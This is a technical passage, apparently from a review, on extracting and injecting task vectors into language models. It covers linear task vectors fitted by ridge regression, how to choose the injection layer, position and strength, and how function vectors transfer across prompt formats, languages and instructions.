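$$W = Y H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The penalty is necessary because LLaMA-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so with only 256 queries, infinitely many matrices would fit the data perfectly. Kwon and colleagues use $\lambda = 5$, but values of 1 and 10 gave the same accuracy. The number of queries matters more. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% with 64 queries to 75.2% with 256.

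In a made-up example, suppose the first coordinate of the state represents the answer format and the second represents sentiment. Two reviews have the zero-shot states (1, 1) and (1, −1), and demonstrations move them to (2, 4) and (2, −4). The differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their mean is (1, 0), which improves the format but contains nothing about sentiment. With a negligible penalty, the regression gives

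$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix reproduces both differences exactly. For a new, mildly positive review with the state (1, 0.5), it gives the vector (1, 1.5). It amplifies a distinction already present in the zero-shot state.

An equivalent way to write the solution makes the method easier to picture:

$$v(x) = Y\,(H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top h_{\text{zs}}(x)$$

The vector is a weighted sum of the 256 observed differences, with weights that depend on how the new query's state relates to the stored ones. Storing $Y$ and the product to its right takes about 2.1 million numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for the full matrix.

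The extra queries don't need labels, and the method doesn't require choosing a layer or set of heads. But it does require running few-shot prompts for 256 queries in advance, so it saves computation only if many more queries follow.

### Measuring agreement with few-shot prompting

Kwon and colleagues designed the linear task vector to reproduce the few-shot output. Their measure of success is the average KL divergence from the previous section, which they call $d_{\text{NTP}}$, for "next-token probability":

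$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$P_{\text{icl}}$ is the few-shot distribution over the permitted labels, and $P_{\text{tv}}$ is the distribution with the vector.

Minimizing $d_{\text{NTP}}$ directly has no closed-form solution, so the regression minimizes the squared distance between hidden states instead. Kwon and colleagues justify the substitution with a bound:

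$$d_{\text{NTP}} \le C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{tv}}\|^2}$$

Here $h_{\text{tv}}$ is the state after injection. The constant $C_1$ limits how much the output matrix can magnify a difference between states, and $C_2$ limits how much a difference in token scores can change the log-probabilities. KL divergence is an average of differences in log-probability, so it can't exceed the product of these limits and the distance between the states. The square root comes from averaging over queries. The bound guarantees that identical states give identical predictions, but a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions differ, because two states can be far apart in directions that have no effect on the labels.

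Kwon and colleagues computed the correlation between $d_{\text{NTP}}$ and accuracy separately for each kind of vector, using 20 random sets of demonstrations for each. The correlation therefore mainly shows that a method works better with demonstration sets for which it matches the few-shot output more closely. It is weaker evidence for using $d_{\text{NTP}}$ to rank different methods. The linear task vector did have the lowest divergence on all eight benchmarks and the highest average accuracy of the untrained methods, but it wasn't the most accurate on every benchmark.

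Closely matching the few-shot predictions is also only as useful as those predictions are accurate. On Subj, a two-way test of whether a sentence is subjective, LLaMA-2-7B scored just 54.5% with demonstrations. The linear task vector scored 50.3%, while I2CL with scales fitted to correct labels scored 81.6%.

### A constant, a matrix and a network

To test whether the vector needs to depend on the query, Kwon and colleagues kept the injection site and the target the same and changed only the function that produces the vector. The constant is the mean of the 256 differences, which is the best fixed vector by squared error. These are averages over the eight classification benchmarks in LLaMA-3.1-8B:

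| Vector added at the final layer | Accuracy | $d_{\text{NTP}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.48% | – |
| Constant | 55.72% | 0.694 |
| Linear map | 75.21% | 0.147 |
| Two-layer network | 77.74% | 0.132 |

Suppose few-shot prompting gives one of two labels a probability of 90%. A divergence of 0.147 would then correspond to giving that label about 67%, and 0.694 to giving it about 34%.

Letting the vector depend on the query raises accuracy by 19.5 points, and a linear function is enough for most of that gain. The network adds 2.5 points but has to be trained by gradient descent. A 16-layer network reached 79.36%, still below the few-shot accuracy of 82.66%, and took about 5.5 times as long to prepare as the matrix.

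The constant does worse than no vector at all. After the final layer, the model only multiplies the state by its output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$W_{\text{out}}(h_{\text{zs}} + c) = W_{\text{out}} h_{\text{zs}} + W_{\text{out}} c$$

A constant $c$ therefore adds a bonus to each label's score that doesn't depend on the query. This can correct a general preference for one label, but it can't increase the difference between the scores for a good review and a bad one.

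Adding the mean difference between few-shot and zero-shot prompting can also overcorrect. Suppose few-shot prompting favors "positive" by 5 points on a good review and "negative" by 3 on a bad one, while zero-shot prompting favors the correct label by only 0.5 points on each. The mean difference is then 1 point toward "positive". Adding it to the zero-shot margins gives 1.5 and 0.5 in favor of "positive", so the bad review now gets the wrong label.

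#### Why the result is specific to the last layer

This ablation doesn't show that fixed vectors are inadequate in general, because an ordinary task vector patched into an earlier layer of the same model averaged 70.75% on the same benchmarks, 15 points better than the constant. After an earlier injection, the remaining layers can still combine the vector with information about the query, so the same vector can affect different queries differently.

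*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026), for example, describes a learned "context vector" that makes a vision-language model's answers depend more on the query image. The vector increases the final prompt token's attention to the image, most strongly in layers 12 to 15. A constant added after the last layer can't do this because no attention follows it.

Small transformers trained from scratch show a similar difference between layers. Yan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in hidden states came from the interaction between task and token, the term that the opening formula leaves out. This share rose from less than 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last when the next token depended on both the task and the current token, and from less than 0.1% to 12% in a linear regression task. It stayed near or below 1% when the model predicted rolls of a biased die, where the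 current roll doesn't affect the next. This makes sense because the last layer has to represent the answer, which usually depends on the task and the query together.

The constant in the ablation is also the best one only by squared error. A constant trained on labels need not make the zero-shot predictions worse, because it could be zero.

### What a matrix gives up

A fixed vector is easy to study because one can project it onto the vocabulary, compare it with another task's vector, or add the two together. A matrix has no single direction to examine this way. Each query still has its own vector, but averaging those vectors over queries gives a vector close to the constant that performed so badly.

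For classification, the linear task vector is also equivalent to something more familiar. Only the label scores matter, and these are

$$W_{\text{labels}}(I + W)\,h_{\text{zs}}(x)$$

where $W_{\text{labels}}$ holds the rows of the output matrix for the permitted labels. This is a linear classifier on the model's zero-shot state. Because ridge regression fits each output coordinate separately, fitting the changes in label scores directly would give exactly the same predictions. With two labels, the resulting classifier needs only 8,192 numbers.

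So the method amounts to training a linear classifier to imitate few-shot prompting. Its success shows that the zero-shot state already contains much of the information needed to choose a label, in a form that a linear function can extract. We learn little from it about how demonstrations change the computation in earlier layers. The method can't trigger new computation, so it should do poorly when the zero-shot state doesn't contain the answer. For example, it might fail on antonyms if the state after "big →" contains little information about "small".

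Results on harder outputs fit this expectation. Kwon and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1-8B to infer a random linear function of six inputs from 30 examples. The linear task vector had the lowest mean squared error of the methods without demonstrations, at 5.13, compared with 3.97 for few-shot prompting. But always answering zero would have an expected error of 6 on their data, so the vector captured only a small part of the function.

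For longer outputs, they compared several ways of fitting and injecting the vector:

| Fitted at | Injected at | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | – | 28.35 | 22.89 | 22.33% |
| First output token | First output token | 30.46 | 26.01 | 20.44% |
| All output tokens | All output tokens | 29.90 | 25.85 | 28.56% |
| First output token | All output tokens | 17.17 | 20.99 | 1.56% |
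| Few-shot prompting | – | 35.68 | 36.12 | 49.67% |

BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure overlap with a reference text. Even the best version closes less than a third of the gap to few-shot prompting on each task. In mathematics, using the first token's matrix at every step leaves almost no correct answers. As with the car records, the useful vector changes as the output progresses, and a matrix fitted at one point can reduce performance at another.

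### Borrowing demonstrations from a larger model

The classifier view helps explain how the method can transfer a task between models. Models of different sizes have incompatible hidden states, but if they share a tokenizer, their output scores refer to the same tokens. Kwon and colleagues used ridge regression on the hidden state of Qwen-2.5-7B to predict the difference between the few-shot scores of Qwen-2.5-72B and the smaller model's zero-shot scores. At inference, they ran only the smaller model and added the predicted difference to its scores.

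With ten demonstrations for most tasks, the transferred version averaged 80.00% on the eight benchmarks. This was 6.43 points higher than a linear task vector from the 7B model itself, and it matched the 79.96% of the 72B model with its own vector. However, the 7B model reached 80.61% with ordinary few-shot prompting, so transfer did not improve accuracy over prompting.

The change in accuracy also varied widely between tasks. On Subj, accuracy rose by 23.72 points. The larger model's few-shot accuracy on that task was 95.80%, against 76.00% for the smaller model. On TREC, which asks what type of answer a question needs, accuracy fell by 13.16 points. The larger model scored 75.44% there with demonstrations and the smaller one 87.04%, so the smaller model was learning to imitate a less accurate model. Comparing the two models' few-shot accuracy on a small labelled set before transferring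 anything therefore makes sense.

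## Choosing the layer, position and strength of injection

The linear task vector always acts on the final layer, so there is no injection layer to choose. For most other estimators, the choice can determine whether the vector works at all. For example, the raw mean of few-shot hidden states worked much better at layer 15 of GPT-J than at layer 9.

### A sweep on held-out examples

The usual way to choose a layer is to try them all.

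1. Set aside some labelled examples that are neither demonstrations nor test queries.
2. Extract a vector for each candidate layer, or a single vector if the method produces only one.
3. Inject it at each layer in turn and record the accuracy on the held-out examples.
4. If the method has an adjustable strength, repeat step 3 for several values.
5. Fix the best combination and measure its accuracy once, on fresh queries.

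Sweeping the layers takes little compute for an extracted vector. With 32 layers and 32 held-out examples, step 3 needs 1,024 short forward passes, and trying five strengths raises that to 5,120. A learned task vector takes more compute to sweep because each layer needs its own training run.

Step 5 is necessary because the winning score in a sweep is usually too high. With 32 examples, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If ten neighboring layers all had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 82%. In practice the inflation is smaller but not zero, because the layers are tested on the same held-out queries and their errors are partly correlated. For the same reason, a layer in the middle of a broad plateau is a safer choice than an isolated peak a few points higher.

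### The cost in labelled examples

Kwon and colleagues gave their baselines 32 labelled examples per task for choosing such settings. In their work on state vectors, Li and colleagues took ten demonstrations and a dummy query from each dataset and used 30% of the remaining examples as a development set. For a list of 197 countries and capitals, that is about 56 development pairs, more than five times the number of demonstrations.

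A method that tunes the layer, position and strength of injection on held-out examples needs labeled data beyond the demonstrations. Someone with ten demonstrations and 32 held-out examples could instead put all 42 in the prompt or fine-tune on them. Comparing the tuned vector with a ten-shot prompt therefore favors the vector, because only the vector benefits from the other 32 labels.

There are cheaper ways to pick a layer, each with a weakness:

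- **Use a fixed rule.** Todd and colleagues usually inject a third of the way through the model, whatever the task. They adopted this rule because it worked well in practice, and their layer sweeps include the tasks in their main results, so the rule may not be fully independent of those results.
- **Borrow the layer from other tasks.** This needs labels only for the other tasks, but the best layer can vary between tasks.
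- **Reuse the demonstrations.** One can extract the vector from nine demonstrations, test it on the tenth, and rotate. Ten answers per layer are enough to rule out layers that fail completely, but not to rank the good ones.
- **Match the few-shot output.** One can pick the layer where the output with the vector is closest to the few-shot output on unlabelled queries. Kwon and colleagues proposed this divergence as a measure of a vector's quality, so using it to choose layers is an extension of their idea.

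### Layer curves by estimator

The published curves of accuracy by layer differ in shape, partly because they vary different things.

| Estimator | What changes from layer to layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Where the vector is read and where it is written | Peak at a middle layer |
| State vector | How many early layers it covers | Rises until about layer 14 of Llama 2 7B, then falls |
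| Function vector | Only where it is written | Best in early-middle layers, near zero late |
| Learned task vector | A new vector is trained for each layer | Highest early, declines with depth but still works late |

Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors work best at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, even though these models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. Layer 14, for example, is 44% of the way through the 7B model but only 23% of the way through the 30B model. Scaling the layer in proportion to depth could therefore miss the best layer in a large model.

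The state vector's curve is not independent confirmation of a middle-layer peak, because an unrefined state vector is equivalent to a task vector.

For function vectors, the one-third rule gives layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX, and 11 of 32, 14 of 40 and 26 of 80 in the three Llama 2 models. On tasks such as antonyms and capitals, accuracy drops at around layers 20 to 25 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues observed that the drop is sharpest in the largest models. It is therefore safer to choose a layer slightly too early than slightly too late.

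The layer matters less when the answer already appears in the prompt, as in "choose the first item of the list". On most tasks of this kind, GPT-J's accuracy was fairly flat across layers. However, function vectors had little effect at any layer of GPT-J on four tasks: synonyms, sentiment, lowercasing a word's first letter and naming an athlete's sport.

### Whether late layers can use a task vector

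The usual explanation for these curves is that early layers form a representation of the task and later layers apply it. Hendel and colleagues based their procedure on this idea. On this account, a vector read too early would not yet encode the task, and injecting it too late would leave too few layers to apply it.

By the late layers, the arrow's hidden state also contains the model's answer to the dummy query, so patching it in copies that answer to the new query. Li and colleagues give this as a likely reason why state vectors get worse after layer 14. It can't explain why function vectors fail at late layers, because they are averaged over many queries and contain little of any one answer. Their failure is therefore better evidence that the model can't carry out a task injected that late.

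In Llama3.1-8B, learned task vectors beat patched task vectors and function vectors at every layer, with the largest gap in late layers. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* concludes that there is no critical depth beyond which the model can't use an injected vector.

The same experiments do show that the way the vector works changes at a certain depth. On the sentiment task SST-2, vectors injected early affect the hidden state's alignment with the label words only several layers later, while those injected late affect it immediately. The switch happens between layers 18 and 20, about where the hidden states of ordinary few-shot prompts start to align with the labels. To be useful, a vector injected late therefore has to point toward the answers already, but that may not be enough. The function vector for capitals projects onto city names but still fails when injected late, probably because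 it favors capitals in general instead of the right one.

This weakens the idea of a hard cut-off, but perhaps only for some tasks. The published layer curve averages over seven tasks, four of which are classification tasks with two to six labels. A late vector could do well on these just by promoting the permitted labels. That wouldn't work for antonyms, where each query needs a different word. Separate late-layer curves for the word tasks would better test whether late layers can start a new computation.

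The researchers also tested state vectors and I2CL by injecting at one layer at a time in Llama 2 7B on SST-2, and learned task vectors again did better at every layer. This test puts the other two methods at a disadvantage because they normally inject at many layers at once.

### Other positions and several sites

Most methods inject the vector at one layer, at the last token of a zero-shot prompt. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* compares this baseline with five alternatives in Llama3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks. The task vector here is the patched version. Few-shot prompting scores just under 80%.

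| Where the vector goes | Task vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 (baseline) | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Fourth token instead of the last | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
| Last five tokens | 17.97% | 31.88% | 86.43% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.15% | 0.38% | 51.39% |
| Last token, layer 16, few-shot prompt | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

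The learned vectors clearly tolerate more variation, but the comparison exaggerates the weakness of the extracted ones. The function vectors are built from 100 heads and injected halfway through the model. Todd and colleagues used 20 heads and injected at layer 11 for Llama 2 7B, which has the same number of layers and heads.

The setup almost guarantees the fourth-token result. The researchers read each vector at the same position where they write it. The fourth token of a few-shot prompt comes before the end of the first demonstration, so its state can't contain the task. Reading the vector at the last token and writing it at the fourth would be a fairer test of whether position matters.

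Similarly, replacing the last token's state at every fourth layer has the same effect as replacing it only at the last of those layers, because each replacement overwrites the one before. The model then mostly repeats the answer to another query. That answer would often be right by chance on two-way classification but almost never on word tasks, which roughly fits an average accuracy of 19%.

For function vectors, the researchers add a full copy at each chosen layer. With eight layers, the total is eight times the original vector, so the poor result may be due to excessive strength as much as to the choice of layers. The damage also varies between models. In Llama 2 13B, the function vector scored 42.25% with a copy at every fourth layer and 41.59% with a single copy.

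#### When more sites help a learned vector

A learned task vector has separate parameters for each injection site, so adding sites gives it more capacity to fit the task. Injecting at the last five tokens improved accuracy in six of the eight models tested, with the largest gain in Qwen2.5-32B, from 75.59% to 87.24%. Injecting at every fourth layer helped in four models and hurt slightly in the other four. Moving the vector to the fourth token severely reduced accuracy only in Qwen2.5-32B, where it fell to 36.04%.

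Injecting vectors at many layers and the last five tokens reduced accuracy to between 45% and 53% in all eight models. The losses came from the capital, capitalization and antonym tasks, and the researchers suspect overfitting. In a 32-layer model, this setup fits about 40 vectors, or more than 160,000 numbers, to at most a few hundred examples. Another possible cause is that these prompts contain only a word followed by "Answer:", so the last five tokens include the query word. Changing that word's hidden state at many layers could make it hard for the model to recover the word.

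For the last token at every fourth layer, the paper reports 82.44% in its main comparison but 86.43% in a test of different spacings. The second figure is probably a copying error, because it is also the score for the last five tokens at one layer. Spacings of two and eight layers gave 82.40% and 88.50%, so wider spacing did not lower the score.

#### Function vectors and in-context vectors

Brumley and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2-Chat 7B. They normally add the function vector at layer 11 and the in-context vector at every layer. They also tried both methods at the middle one, two and four layers, and function vectors at every layer.

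Adding in-context vectors to fewer layers weakened them in every case. On the four word tasks, no alternative location beat either method's usual one, and function vectors lost considerable accuracy when added to several layers. A distributed function vector also spans several layers, but it adds each head's output at that head's own layer instead of repeating the whole sum.

On detoxification and sentiment transfer, however, function vectors improved by 10.36% when moved to the middle layer, and by up to 21.36% when added to the two middle layers. Brumley and colleagues suggest that broad changes of style may need a stronger intervention, or may depend on later layers than word tasks do. The extra gain from the second layer could also come from doubling the total injection strength. The text began to break down when they used more than two layers.

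Outputs longer than one token also require a choice about whether to keep injecting the vector after the first generated token. Todd and colleagues add the function vector at the last prompt token and at each generated token, while the in-context vector method adds its vector at every token position from the start.

### Setting the strength

The methods differ in who or what sets the strength:

| Method | How the strength is set |
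|---|---|
| Patched task vector, state vector | No strength, because the vector replaces what was there |
| In-context vector | A free scale, chosen by the user |
| Function vector | Added at its natural length in the original method |
| I2CL | Gradient descent fits scales for every layer |
| Learned task vector | Training determines the vector's length |

I2CL needs no held-out set to fit its scales, because it fits them on the same demonstrations it averages over. The in-context vector needs the most tuning, because its best strength varies so much between tasks.

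Studies disagree on whether scaling a function vector helps. Brumley and colleagues got incoherent text when they varied the scale, whereas Wang and colleagues searched over scales as well as layers and reported the best accuracy.

When Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors, they tried many strengths and numbers of demonstrations for in-context vectors and reported the best combination for each task, but did no such search for function vectors. Function vectors still did better on all the word tasks, so that result is solid. The lead of in-context vectors on detoxification and sentiment transfer may be partly due to the extra tuning.

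Strength and layer also interact. What matters is the length of the injected vector relative to the hidden state it joins:

$$r = \frac{\alpha\,\|v\|}{\|h_\ell\|}$$

Hidden states differ greatly in scale between layers, so a sweep over layers at a fixed $\alpha$ also varies the relative strength $r$. For example, if the hidden state had length 10 at layer 8 and 40 at layer 24, a vector of length 5 would amount to 50% of the first but only 12.5% of the second. Part of a decline at late layers could then be due to the lower relative strength. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* cites these differences in scale as the reason for the poor results of one experiment that added vectors at every layer. Trying a few values of $r$ at each layer, instead of a few values of $\alpha$, avoids the problem.

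### Signs of too much strength

When the strength is too high, the model repeats itself. One of the outputs that Brumley and colleagues collected consists of little more than "However, the law" over and over. They measure this with generation entropy, a weighted average of the entropies of two-word and three-word sequences. For sequences of $n$ words, the entropy is

$$H_n = -\sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 p(g)$$

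where $p(g)$ is the share of the text's sequences that are $g$. Nine different words in a row contain eight different pairs, so $H_2$ is 3. Nine words that alternate between "A" and "B" contain only two different pairs, and $H_2$ falls to 1. A single repeated word gives 0.

A good vector barely changes generation entropy. On capitalization, the best in-context vector more than doubled accuracy, while entropy went from 3.23 to 3.21. With the random-string pairs that worked badly for rewriting, entropy fell from 3.49 to 2.74 on detoxification and from 3.52 to 2.37 on sentiment transfer.

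For those rewriting tests, Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs with an entropy above 2.0, and considered only vectors for which at least 60% of outputs passed that threshold. Discarding the other outputs can overstate how well a vector works. If 60% of outputs pass and 96% of those are non-toxic, only 58% of all outputs are both readable and non-toxic. Counting the discarded outputs as failures gives a more accurate score.

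One can start with a low strength, raise it in steps, and record accuracy and entropy at each step. The best setting is the most accurate one whose entropy stays close to that of the model without a vector. The outputs should have similar lengths, because longer texts have room for more distinct sequences. They also need to be long enough to show repetition, so a strength chosen on one-word answers may be too high for whole sentences.

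## Prompt format and the number of demonstrations

Every task representation comes from prompts with a particular layout and particular examples in a particular order. If it represents the task, these details should matter little. One test of layout is whether a vector still works in prompts with another format, and a second is whether prompts in that format produce the same vector. Function vectors often keep working in a new format, but extracting them from prompts in that format can give a vector that points in an almost unrelated direction.

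### Injecting a vector into another format

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from GPT-J using their usual prompts, then injected them into 20 other templates with different labels and separators. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0%, compared with 6.2% without the vector and 57.5% with the vector in the original template, so about two thirds of the gain remained in the new templates. Results varied widely between templates, so the average poorly predicts accuracy on any one of them.

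The antonym vector also worked in running text. The model would normally continue "The word 'big' means" with a definition, but with the vector it named the opposite far more often. The state vector of Li and colleagues also worked on ordinary questions about which instrument a musician played.

A vector extracted from prompts in one language can also work in another. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B name the emotions expressed in sentences from five languages. They extracted function vectors from five-shot prompts in each language and injected them into zero-shot prompts in every language. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each emotion and averages the results over the emotions. The last column averages the vectors from the four other languages.

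| Language of the test sentence | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 71.6 |

A vector from another language works almost as well as one from the same language, and slightly better for German and Chinese. These prompts contained an instruction. In a harder version, Xue and colleagues removed the instruction and listed colors and nations as well as emotions, so the model sometimes answered "yellow". Scores then ranged from 0 to 8 without a vector and from 36 to 65 with one.

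However, these tests change only the language of the sentence. The template, the list of emotions and the answers stay in English, so the tests never apply the vector to a different layout or set of outputs.

### Extracting a vector from another format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tests a larger change of format. It uses seven relations, such as antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. Each multiple-choice question lists four words labelled (a) to (d), and the model answers with a letter. The researchers ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

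Function vectors extracted from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those extracted from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. Within a format, vectors for different relations were very similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. By this measure, the multiple-choice vector for antonyms is much closer to the multiple-choice vector for plurals than to the open-ended vector for antonyms.

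The vectors still clustered by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself, so the difference between answering with a letter and answering with a word doesn't fully explain the clustering. The vectors also stayed nearly orthogonal when the researchers used only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats.

#### Heads that respond to the relation in any format

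The same study looks for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. It uses representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, on each head separately:

1. Run all the prompts and store the head's output at the last token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair with a 1 if both prompts show the same relation, whatever their format, and with a 0 otherwise.
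4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$\mathrm{RSA}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho_{\text{rank}}\Big(\cos\big(a_{\ell j}(p),\, a_{\ell j}(q)\big),\; \mathbf{1}[p \text{ and } q \text{ show the same relation}]\Big)$$

computed over all pairs of prompts $p$ and $q$. If a head gives similar outputs for antonym prompts in English, in French and in multiple choice, and different outputs for plurals, it scores high. A head that mainly distinguishes multiple-choice from open-ended prompts scores low. The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is called a concept vector.

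Causal mediation mostly selects different heads. The top-20 lists for the two measures share one head in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Qwen 2.5 72B, although both kinds of head lie in similar layers. RSA measures only how a head's outputs are organized, so it can select heads that have little effect on the answer.

#### Steering with concept vectors

To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. They wanted the vector to make the models return to the first relation. Without a vector, the models tended to continue translating. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the first part of the French word "sale" a probability of 49%, and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers injected an antonym vector.

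| Vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the starts of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and the language, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector favored the English antonym in all three cases. Across all tests, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

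However, concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They could only strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrated, so they can't replace demonstrations, no matter how stable they are.

The function vectors in these tests were also unusual. The researchers chose the number of heads and the strength on antonym prompts, and the best settings used one to five heads at 10 to 15 times their natural strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, the function vector was the output of a single head. A sum of 20 heads at natural strength might depend less on format.

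### Why nearly orthogonal vectors can both work

These findings may seem to contradict the transfer results. One difference is that the templates of Todd and colleagues all asked for the same output, whereas multiple choice also requires the model to compare options and choose a letter. But even nearly orthogonal vectors can have a useful part in common, as these made-up vectors show:

| Vector | Open-ended layout | Multiple-choice layout | Antonym | Plural |
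|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, open-ended | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Antonyms, multiple choice | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Plurals, multiple choice | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, while the two multiple-choice vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The layout makes up most of each vector's length, so it largely determines the cosine similarity. But both antonym vectors contain the same antonym signal, and a later layer that uses only the third coordinate would respond equally to both.

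*Causality ≠ Invariance* concludes from the near-orthogonality that function vectors contain no format-independent task direction that a linear method could find. The example shows why this doesn't follow from cosines of raw vectors. A better test would first subtract from each vector its format's average over all seven relations. This is the mean-centring from the second section, applied to each format separately.

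The same caution applies to high similarities. Xue and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 between vectors from different languages in Qwen3-8B, and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. They take this as evidence of a shared task direction, but their transfer scores are much better evidence, because all their prompts had the same template and labels, which would make the vectors similar in any case.

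Cross-format patching tests more directly whether the formats share anything useful. The RSA study repeated the causal test of each head, but took the head's mean output from prompts in one format and patched it into shuffled-label prompts in another. The table gives the largest average indirect effect of any head in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Head outputs from | Into open-ended English | Into open-ended French | Into multiple choice |
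|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | – | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | 0.41 | – | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | 0.23 | 0.12 | – |

An output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct English answer on open-ended prompts by 23 points on average, so it must contain information that is useful in both formats. Outputs from open-ended prompts hardly helped on multiple-choice prompts, perhaps because knowing that the task is antonyms is not enough to pick the right letter. The heads with the largest effects were again mostly from the function-vector set, and none were among the top concept-vector heads.

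This makes it harder to explain why the multiple-choice function vector produced brackets in the steering test. One possible reason is that the steering test multiplied the whole vector by 10, including the part that represents the layout, while patching uses a head's output at its natural length.

The safest choice is to extract the vector from prompts in the same format as those it will be used on. If that isn't possible, subtracting the average for the source format is worth trying before increasing the vector's strength.

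### Vectors from instructions

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" can set the same task without demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does about equally well with either kind of prompt, with an average accuracy of 85% on some 50 tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two kinds of prompt also produce the same function vector.

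Davidson and colleagues had a larger model write instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. The causal test also requires prompts that lack the task, but an instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced each instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. The rest of the procedure was the same as for demonstrations, with 20 heads per vector.

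In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had only seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads in the larger model would share 0.4 heads on average. But it is too small to use a ranking from one kind of prompt for the other without testing it.

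Davidson and colleagues also paired the heads selected using one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, with the mean outputs from the other. Accuracy fell with both pairings, but usually less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations. They conclude that the instruction heads also play a minor role with demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful with instructions.

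Their causal scores support this only in absolute terms. With demonstrations, the instruction heads had 16 to 25% of the average effect of the demonstration heads in the four main models. With instructions, the demonstration heads had 28 to 50% of the average effect of the instruction heads. The demonstration heads therefore transfer better relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt. The apparent asymmetry may mean that mean outputs from demonstrations make better vectors, whichever heads supply them.

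Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either alone in three of the four models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where injecting a third of the way through the model worked poorly. Adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well as adding both, so part of the benefit comes from the greater strength. The result therefore doesn't show that the two vectors contain complementary information. A fair test would compare the pair with a single vector at its own best strength.

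### Demonstrations per prompt and prompts averaged

"A vector from 100 examples" could mean one prompt with 100 demonstrations, ten prompts with ten each, or 100 prompts with one each. These give different estimates because adding demonstrations to a prompt specifies the task more clearly, while averaging over more prompts reduces noise from particular words and orders. Averaging over a thousand two-shot prompts won't compensate if two demonstrations are too few to identify the task.

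With few labelled pairs, one can still make many prompts by shuffling the order and using a different pair as the query each time. But these prompts share most of their content, so their errors are correlated. If each prompt's vector has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean over $N$ prompts is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

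With $\rho = 0.3$, for example, averaging ten prompts reduces the variance to 37% of its original value, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 31%. Beyond that point, adding new pairs helps more than rearranging the old ones.

#### How many demonstrations a prompt needs

Simple tasks seem to need few demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues varied the number in one task and found that three or more were enough.

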